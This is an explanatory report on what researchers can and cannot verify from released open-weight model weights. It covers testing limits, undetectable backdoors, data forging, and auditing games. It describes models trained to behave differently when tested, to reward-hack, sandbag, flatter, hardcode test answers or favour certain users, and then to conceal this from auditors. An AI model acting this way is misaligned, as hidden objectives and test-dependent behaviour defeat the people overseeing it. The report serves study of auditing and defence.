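# What External Researchers Can and Cannot Verify from Released Model Weights

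## What a weight release contains and what it leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Scientific American article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers while the model takes in text, until the model can predict and then produce humanlike writing. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers and sell access to the models. Other companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

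Downloading a model's weights gives researchers the model itself but not its history. Researchers cannot get the model itself by talking to a hosted chatbot. Developers make claims about both the model and its history, such as that it refuses dangerous requests or that its training rewarded honesty. Researchers with only the published files can check some of these claims but not others.

### The files

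Weights account for nearly all of a release's size. When Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) took up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

Several much smaller files make those numbers usable. A configuration file records the network's architecture, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the network handles as numbers, and turns the network's output back into text. A chat template specifies how to turn a conversation into one long string, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Testers need the right template because a model that receives a conversation in an unfamiliar format may ramble, or refuse less often, for reasons unrelated to the claim they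 are testing.

Most releases also include a model card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, limits and risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Many developers warn only that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how they tested it or when its safeguards failed. Outsiders cannot check such a warning, since hardly any result could contradict it. Developers also rarely disclose in any standard form whether a model was trained on another model's outputs.

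### What an outsider can do with them

Researchers who hold the files can run the model as often as their computing budget allows, without an account, a rate limit or monitoring by the developer. They can write their own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or leave it out. They can generate ten thousand answers to one question and count the harmful ones. They can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, while a chat user sees only the token chosen. They can record activations, the intermediate values the network computes, and change them to see how the output shifts. They can also edit the weights directly or change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples.

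A downloaded file also stays the same. A company that hosts a closed model can replace or withdraw it, and after that nobody can repeat an earlier test. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a group of researchers who set out to measure GPT-4's mathematical ability before they had API access. They had to use the chat website, where they could not find out which version was answering or adjust the randomness of the replies.

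Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied what researchers use weights for in practice. They chose eight families of open model, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and for each family reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Of these 258, 67% involved fine-tuning, 27% involved examining a model's internals, and 27% involved compression, which makes a model smaller or reduces the computing it needs. Various other modifications appeared in 16%, further pre-training and combining models in about 8% each, and hardware tests in 1%. The shares overlap because one paper can involve several of these uses.

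In a smaller review of research on closed models, by contrast, Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which relied on prompting. A separate, targeted search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 models through the company's interface. Users could upload at most 512 megabytes of training data and see a few summary measures of progress, but not the model's internals.

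These figures provide limited information about auditing. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the shares don't measure how often researchers test open models that way. Most of the fine-tuning was done to develop models, with 149 of the 174 papers in that group training a model on new data, often to improve it at a subject such as chemistry or Chinese. The 27% share for examination comes closest to a rate of inspection, but much of that work aimed to understand networks in general rather than check a developer's claim.

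Size is another obstacle. Most of the models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Kimi K3 is forty times as large as the top of that range. Anyone may download it, but far fewer groups can afford to run it, and even fewer can afford to fine-tune it.

### What stays with the developer

The published weights are the result of training. The developer usually keeps almost everything about the training process private, including the pre-training text and the examples later used to turn the model into an assistant. The entry for Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2 in the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue that records openness component by component, is typical. It links to the weights of the base model (the model after pre-training) and the finished assistant, but the training data fields for both are empty.

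Reward signals are missing as well. After pre-training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grades may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check. A release contains the adjusted weights but not the grades or the rules used to assign them. If a developer states in a model card that training rewarded honesty, an outsider has no record to check this claim against.

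Developers seldom publish the training code with its settings, or the logs that would show failed runs, changes of plan and internal test results. They also usually keep intermediate checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, private. If a developer releases the base model as well as the assistant, researchers can compare the model before and after the later stages of training, but they still cannot see when during those stages a behaviour appeared.

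A weight release also leaves out the rest of the deployed service, including the system prompt, filters, tools and serving software through which people use the model in a company's app. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that developers often rely on filters to detect and block harmful uses, and that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable these filters even where the developer releases them. Researchers who get a dangerous answer from the downloaded model therefore cannot conclude that the app would give it too. If the app refuses a request, the refusal may come from a filter rather than the model.

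### Between closed and fully open

Open-weight models fall between closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a website or programming interface, and fully open models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, whose developers publish the data and code along with the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives NVIDIA's Nemotron models as the main example of an intermediate case, since NVIDIA releases much, but not all, of the training data.

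The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it does not require them to release the full dataset. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required data information.

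Disclosure used to be more common. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 and found that the share going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download, because small models for search and classification, such as Google's BERT, dominated the early years. The 39% also covers image and speech models and the work of hobbyists, so it does not contradict Mozilla's count of zero among sixteen notable releases.

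Scrutiny of open weights matters partly because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a composite benchmark index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

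Outsiders can therefore examine models about as capable as the best commercial products of several months earlier. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so the real lag is probably longer. Findings about Kimi also do not carry over to a closed model with the same score, because its makers may have trained it quite differently.

### Whether open weights amount to transparency

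People who work on AI policy disagree about how much credit a developer deserves for publishing weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in favour, saying that outside researchers, regulators and civil society groups can audit an open-weight model for bugs, biases and gaps between a developer's claims and the model's behaviour. They add that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can use the same tools as real attackers. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in the case for openness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues concede that nobody can reproduce a training run from weights alone. Casper and colleagues give an example of the benefit: after DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent groups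 could do safety research on a system near the frontier.

Sceptics reply that weights without data and documentation leave the important decisions hidden. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that limited disclosure gives people grounds for mistrust, because they don't know what a developer withheld or why, and that users may be unable to audit such a system fully. The OSI also has a position to defend, because it wrote the stricter standard.

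Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) partly supports the sceptics. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, and the mean score was 41. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights, so releasing weights does not guarantee wider disclosure. But as a group, the five open-weight developers in the sample scored higher than the eight closed ones in every domain.

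The index, however, measures what companies tell the public, and weights are useful because they let researchers learn things no company has disclosed. If a developer publishes nothing about political bias in its model, a graduate student with the weights can measure the bias in an afternoon. Such measurements cannot produce the list of documents the developer trained on. Tse and colleagues are right about questions of model behavior, such as bias, and the OSI is right about questions of training data. Their disagreement persists largely because both sides use the word "audit" for both kinds of question.

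A related complaint is that the weights are the wrong thing to audit. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, by Mark Surman, summarises a framework that he and others published in *Communications of the ACM*. Under this framework, the openness of each component is a matter of degree, and safety depends as much on the surrounding system, with its safeguards and moderation, as on the model. The objection is fair when someone judges a whole product from tests of its weights, but it isn't a reason to avoid testing the weights.

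### Five kinds of claim and three verdicts

It helps to ask of any statement by a developer what it is about. The table sorts such statements into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence in a weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the released file | The model refuses to help with nerve agents | A copy to question without limit |
| Internal mechanisms | The model does not internally represent whether it is under test | Every weight, and every activation on any input |
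| Training data and lineage | The developer did not train the model on a rival's outputs | Indirect traces, such as memorised text or resemblance to another model |
| Training objective | Training rewarded honest answers | The result of training, without the rewards |
| Deployed service | The company's app runs the published weights | A reference copy to compare with the app |

Claims about alignment, meaning that a model pursues the goals its developers intended, tend to mix claims about training, behaviour and internal mechanisms. "We trained our assistant to be honest, and it is" contains one claim about the training objective and another about behaviour. If the developer also means that the model has no concealed aim, that is a claim about internal mechanisms. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a model can give honest answers in every test even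 though its training rewarded whatever answers raters liked.

With access only to the weights, a researcher can reach one of three verdicts on each claim. A claim *can be confirmed* if tests on the released files could supply enough positive evidence to satisfy a reasonable sceptic, which is the ordinary standard of empirical science, not mathematical proof. For example, a tester can confirm the claim "The model can write a working sorting program" by watching the model do so.

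A claim *can be refuted but not confirmed* if a single counterexample would disprove it but no feasible number of passed tests would prove it. "The model never explains how to make a nerve agent" is such a claim, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Failed attempts to refute it are still some evidence that it is true, and stronger evidence when the testers were skilled and had time. A claim's verdict can also depend on its wording. For example, "the model refuses 99% of the requests in this published test set" can be confirmed, because anyone can run the set and count the refusals.

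A claim *cannot be decided* if no available test can distinguish the files an outsider would have if it were true from the files they would have if it were false. Many claims about rewards may fall into this category, since two developers might reward different things and end up with models that behave alike in every test anyone runs. Such a claim could become decidable if researchers develop a better forensic test or the developer releases the training logs.

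## What theory says weights can and cannot settle

Testing can refute the claim that a model never misbehaves, but no feasible amount of testing can confirm it, because the claim covers every possible input. Under the definition of an alignment property in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a program likewise lacks the property if it misbehaves on even one input. Anyone who finds such an input for a downloaded model can publish it so that others with the same file can check it.

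### What a clean test record implies

Testers who find no failures can still set an upper limit on how common failures are. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently from a large pool and the model handles them all properly. If a fraction p of the pool would make the model fail, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p reaches about 0.001, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean results.

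A service that answers ten million requests a day could keep its failure rate just under a 0.1% ceiling and still fail almost 10,000 times a day.

The ceiling also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way and from the same pool as the test prompts. Three thousand rewordings of thirty requests are not independent draws. Someone attacking a model looks for prompts that make it fail instead of drawing them at random, so the ceiling does not apply to those prompts.

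A simulation in Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) shows that a good test record can be badly misleading. Simulated agents had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge in the test layouts, but appeared only half the time in the deployment layouts, which represented real use. One agent avoided lava everywhere. Another kept to the safe path when it detected plenty of guardrails and otherwise took a shortcut through the lava. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In the deployment layouts, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. An upper bound on the failure rate computed from the test episodes would have been valid only for the test layouts.

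### How many triggers there are to try

Some failures are too rare for random sampling to find. A model might behave well except when its input contains a trigger, a particular pattern that switches on a different behaviour. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tester can check every one-token trigger at the end of a given prompt in 100,000 runs, which is easy with a downloaded model. This proves whether any single token acts as a trigger at the end of that prompt, but checking every two-token trigger there would take ten billion runs.

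With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁹, or 10⁴⁵, possible nine-token inputs. A machine that tried a billion of these every second would need more than a billion billion times the age of the universe to try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the general rule that the number of inputs grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the input's length, and that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try all of them. Testers with the weights can get clues from the model's internal values about which inputs to try, as practical trigger scanners do.

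### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Besides a secret string, a trigger could be anything that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, such as the wording of a system prompt or the style of the questions. Santos-Grueiro treats this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical question of whether data could ever distinguish one explanation from the others.

In his argument, an *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure that determines which conversations the tester can observe. An *alignment hypothesis* specifies how the model behaves in every possible conversation, including those nobody tests. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that correlates with being tested. This includes a model that has overfitted to the format of its tests without any intention to deceive. Two hypotheses are *indistinguishable* under a regime if they assign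 the same probability to every possible set of test results. A hypothesis is *verifiable* only if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite part of the possible conversations.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some in which the model reacts to the test signal.
- At least two of the hypotheses agree on everything the tester observes and differ elsewhere.

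Under these assumptions, no number of behavioural tests in that regime can tell the two hypotheses apart. Each observed conversation is equally probable under both, so any rule for judging the results is as likely to return the verdict "aligned" under one as under the other.

The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, so it matters whether real models satisfy it. To provide an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 1,500 training examples. The model learned to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. On new user prompts, the model chose the expected label every time. But when he reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds.

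The experiment shows that someone with one graphics processor can install a test-dependent switch by ordinary fine-tuning. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reason to doubt that training naturally steers models away from such switches. That inference is a stretch, because he trained the switch in on purpose, using labels instead of real refusals, and the result does not show how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

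He also derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment. If the model's input carries I nats of information about whether a test is under way (nats are the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), the probability of any given action can differ by at most √(2I). With 0.005 nats, for example, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Testers can therefore narrow the gap by making tests resemble ordinary use. Having the weights helps, because whoever runs the model controls its whole input, including the system prompt. But outsiders usually lack a sample of the developer's real user traffic to imitate.

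### What access to the weights adds

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs, but a researcher with the weights has more information. If two models of the same architecture, run with the same software and settings, behave differently on even one input, then their weights differ. The weights therefore contain the information that distinguishes a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

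A difference between two weight files proves little by itself, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the file but not the model's behaviour. Under Santos-Grueiro's more useful condition, researchers can separate two hypotheses if the hypotheses predict different activations on some tested conversation, even where the outputs match. A model that checks for signs of a test has to compute something from those signs, and that computation may be visible in its activations. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that present tools can find it reliably. Researchers must also interpret any internal difference they find, and a network's internals often fit more than one explanation.

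*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the main proofs that checking a network's properties is hard in general. For feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds on every input is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. For one simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, checking even simple properties can require memory that grows exponentially.

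These are worst-case results, and Großmann says they do not make every model or every property hard to check. Undecidability in particular matters less for a released model with a fixed maximum input length, because such a model accepts only finitely many inputs. A tester could in principle try them all, but there are too many to do so in practice.

### Why weights do not fix their own history

Weights determine a model's behavior but not its training history, as a simple counting argument suggests. If a training set can take up more bits than the weights, there are more possible training sets than possible weight files, so under a fixed training procedure, some different training sets must produce exactly the same file. This argument does not show that anyone could find such sets, or that they would contain plausible text.

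*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a practical method. The paper studies machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model, for instance after a legal request. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, works in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error, and applies the average of these changes.

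Two different batches can have nearly the same average gradient. A developer who logs every checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one can therefore replace each batch that contains a disputed example with one that does not, and leave the checkpoints unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. A verifier who reruns every step and tolerates small numerical errors would accept both the true log and the forged one.

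The theorem relies on the fact that the averages of large batches tend to be close to each other. If the change from a single example has total variance σ², the probability that the average change over a batch of b examples lies further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²), which shrinks towards zero as b grows. So for two datasets drawn from the same source, the probability that one can forge the other within any fixed tolerance approaches 1 as batches get larger.

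Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They picked a training step that had used a particular image, generated many random batches without that image, and kept the one that best reproduced the step. With large batches, the resulting weights were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the originals. The distance stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the replacements came from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. They concluded that nobody can verify unlearning by examining the weights, and that an auditor has to check the process that produced them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves a related result for a mathematically convenient class of loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), showing that replacing a data point with a very different one can leave the trained model almost unchanged.

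The earlier method allows small errors. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues required exact equality instead. They found conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same step, and a verifier can check these conditions efficiently on real checkpoints. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including checkpoints that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They attributed the contradiction to the difference in definitions. They also found that the small errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models. In a talk on the work, Baluta proposed the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

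Whether a verifier can require an exact match depends partly on hardware. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) retrained steps of four networks, the largest with about 5.7 million parameters. On the original graphics processor, with the right settings, they could reproduce a step of LeNet exactly. On a different processor, the result differed by about 10⁻⁶ because the two chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. A verifier who accepted only an exact match would reject an honest developer whose original hardware was no longer available.

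Suliman and colleagues concluded that existing forgeries would not fool a verifier who had measured this noise beforehand. When they replaced whole batches, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times the noise in two of the three number formats they tried, and at least 100 times in the third. Replacing one example in a large batch sometimes brought the error close to the noise, but not consistently throughout training.

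The reply by Baluta and colleagues thus greatly weakens the claim that a developer can fake a training log, but it is little help to a researcher who has no log. Every test in the exchange requires two consecutive checkpoints and the batch said to connect them, and a weight release usually contains only the last checkpoint. Even proving that only one batch could have produced a given step does not rule out a different sequence of checkpoints leading to the same final weights.

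Researchers cannot determine from weights alone whether a developer trained on exactly the dataset it names, but the weights may still hold evidence about particular documents. Membership inference, for example, looks for statistical signs that a given text was in the training data.

The same difficulty affects claims about rewards, which matter more for alignment. Suppose one scoring rule for reinforcement learning rewards honest answers, and another rewards answers that seem honest to the grader. If both rules give the same grade to every answer the model produces in training, and the runs are otherwise identical, the final weights will be identical too, so no examination of them could reveal which rule the developer used.

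### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A model's hidden behaviour, unlike its history, is always present in the weights, but it can be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain networks. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm returns an accurate model with a backdoor. Anyone who has the firm's secret key can reverse a decision by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

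A backdoor is *undetectable* in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. Their results depend on how much the person checking the model can see.

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, every procedure for training classifiers admits a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. In this construction, the weights may reveal that someone has added a mechanism, but even a person who reads them cannot efficiently find one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

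For someone with full access to the weights, the architecture and the training data, the theorem covers a much narrower class of networks, those with a single hidden layer trained by random Fourier features. This method draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common and simple type of artificial neuron. This result assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard.

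The full-access theorem does not cover large language models, because they have many layers, generate text, and undergo long training that adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their full-access construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem therefore does not show that any released language model has an undetectable backdoor. But if its cryptographic assumptions hold, it rules out a general guarantee that sufficiently skilled analysis of the weights will always expose a backdoor.

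In data poisoning, a common kind of attack, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor introduced only through the labels of such examples cannot be cryptographically protected. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails because the model cannot learn it either.

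Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. When the secret was a random key that made the trigger computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The result is of limited use to an outsider because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a weight file does not contain. Kaneko also assumes that the attacker can change only the labels, whereas a dishonest developer controls the random numbers used in training and can edit the weights directly. As he notes, Goldwasser and colleagues used the random numbers, and Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a cryptographic backdoor into the weights. His theorem is therefore more reassuring about an honest developer who unknowingly collected poisoned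 text than about a developer who wants to hide something.

### What researchers can prove

Researchers have proved some properties of trained networks. In neural network verification, they precisely specify a property and a set of inputs, then prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A typical property is that an image classifier's answer stays the same as long as each pixel changes only slightly.

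*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid progress on this problem, even though it is NP-hard in general. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN compute upper and lower limits on each neuron's value across the whole set of inputs, instead of trying inputs one at a time, and carry these limits forward through the network. If the limits on the final output exclude every wrong answer, the proof is complete.

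Scale is the main constraint. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge to verify. A model such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well beyond this range, even allowing for thousands of parameters per neuron. Text adds another difficulty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a proof about all inputs is practical only when the set of inputs has a compact description, such as all strings that match a certain pattern. The set of all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens gives a prover no such structure to use.

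Undetectable backdoors also limit verification. An efficient tool that certified every honestly trained robust classifier and rejected every backdoored copy would be a backdoor detector. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient detector can exist for the networks their full-access theorem covers.

Another approach uses an understanding of how a network works to shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input. If a researcher can show from the weights that the model always favours larger numbers by some margin, a proof can cover many inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes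 the method as turning an explanation of the network into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found early evidence that better understanding of a network shortens the proofs. A more faithful explanation also yields a higher guaranteed minimum, so the guarantee can be used to check the explanation. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that their explanations left out. A proof has to allow for the greatest harm this part could do, and that allowance grows through the calculation until the guarantee becomes weak. Their transformers had one layer and lacked several components of ordinary language models.

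A proof also requires a property that someone can state exactly, such as "outputs the largest number." Honesty can't be stated that exactly, but researchers could substitute a property that can, such as that a particular automatic classifier never labels the model's answers dishonest. The theorem would then be about the classifier's labels, and its value as evidence of honesty would depend on how accurately the classifier detected dishonesty.

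## Experiments in which auditors look for planted behaviours

Nobody can prove that a large language model has no hidden aims, so auditors have to search for them. They can't measure how well their methods work by testing them on ordinary released models, because nobody knows whether those models have hidden aims. If an auditor spends a month on one and reports nothing unusual, either the model has no hidden aims or the auditor missed them.

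Researchers train a behaviour into a model, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the auditors name it correctly. If they include models with no planted behaviour, they can also count false alarms.

### A contest between four teams

In the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during reinforcement learning. The model produced whatever these graders overrate, even where users would not want it. They then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three uncovered it.

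The three successful teams could examine both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts through an API, so the contest does not show whether the weights or the data made the difference. The training data was a strong clue because it included documents describing the graders' mistakes. Researchers who download an open-weight model get the weights but not the training data, and none of the four teams worked under those conditions.

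*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describes a similar contest in which the planted behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests. According to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), the auditors could not identify the underperforming models with black-box access alone.

### Fifty-six models and an automatic investigator

People cannot repeat such a contest once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, which starts afresh each time, instead of human auditors, and 56 models instead of one. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

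Each copy has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or promoting itself, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain settings. One copy favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and a third responds to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases.

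Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in half of the models by training them on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 made-up documents about PRISM-4 that described testers observing the behaviour in evaluations. Training on these descriptions was enough to make the models display it.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had another model rewrite them into unrevealing answers, and trained the models on those answers. For half of the models, they also used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to penalise the original confessions, which concealed the behaviour better. They produced 56 models by combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting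 them and two ways of training concealment.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, instructed to identify the planted behaviour. By default it could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the guesses correct, which is generous scoring. Each set of tools got 16 runs on each model, or 896 runs in total. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results include no false-alarm rate.

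Three of the tools change how the investigator draws text from the model:

- *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue from there.
- *User persona sampling* makes the model write the next user message instead of the assistant's reply.
- *Text completion* drops the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of these techniques alone and with a helper. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the technique, runs them and returns the results to the investigator.

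| Tools added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester with preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without a helper, the investigator made poor use of the techniques. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

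Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models after the milder concealment training and in 82.6% after KTO. The models trained on conversations and then with KTO were much harder to audit. No tool beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

Tools that read or change activations helped less. They included two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into more readable parts), and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words). On the document-trained models with milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference, and on the KTO models they lowered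 the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

White-box tools scored low partly because the investigator made poor use of their evidence. On the model that hardcodes test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features connected with the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made the investigation worse, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and sent the investigator after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence, so the low scores do not show that the weights lack the information.

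A good clue can make a planted behaviour much easier to find. The planted scepticism towards AI regulation, for example, appears only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either text completion or prefilling plus a helper.

### Why some black-box tools need the weights

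The three techniques that performed best are black-box methods, since they use only the model's inputs and outputs. But they require control over the exact string that enters the model, which chat services often don't give users. Auditors may therefore do worse with a hosted chatbot than with downloaded weights.

A chat app adds the template's turn markers to every message, and users cannot remove them. An auditor therefore cannot use the app to make the model write a user's message, which requires ending the input just after the marker that opens a user's turn, or to run text completion, which requires an input with no markers. Some developers' APIs permit prefilling or raw completion, but the developer can withdraw these options at any time, whereas anyone who runs the weights on their own computer keeps them permanently.

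This control explains how the investigator caught the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. In ordinary conversation, the model treated the investigator like anyone else. Under user persona sampling with a helper, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The investigator then compared how the model responded to people from different AI companies. When the model had received the milder concealment training, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, and none of the white-box tools helped.

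Weights therefore helped the AuditBench investigator mainly by allowing unusual ways of sampling, and only secondarily by exposing activations.

### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Auditors who can get both a fine-tuned model and the model it started from can also subtract one from the other and study only what the fine-tuning changed.

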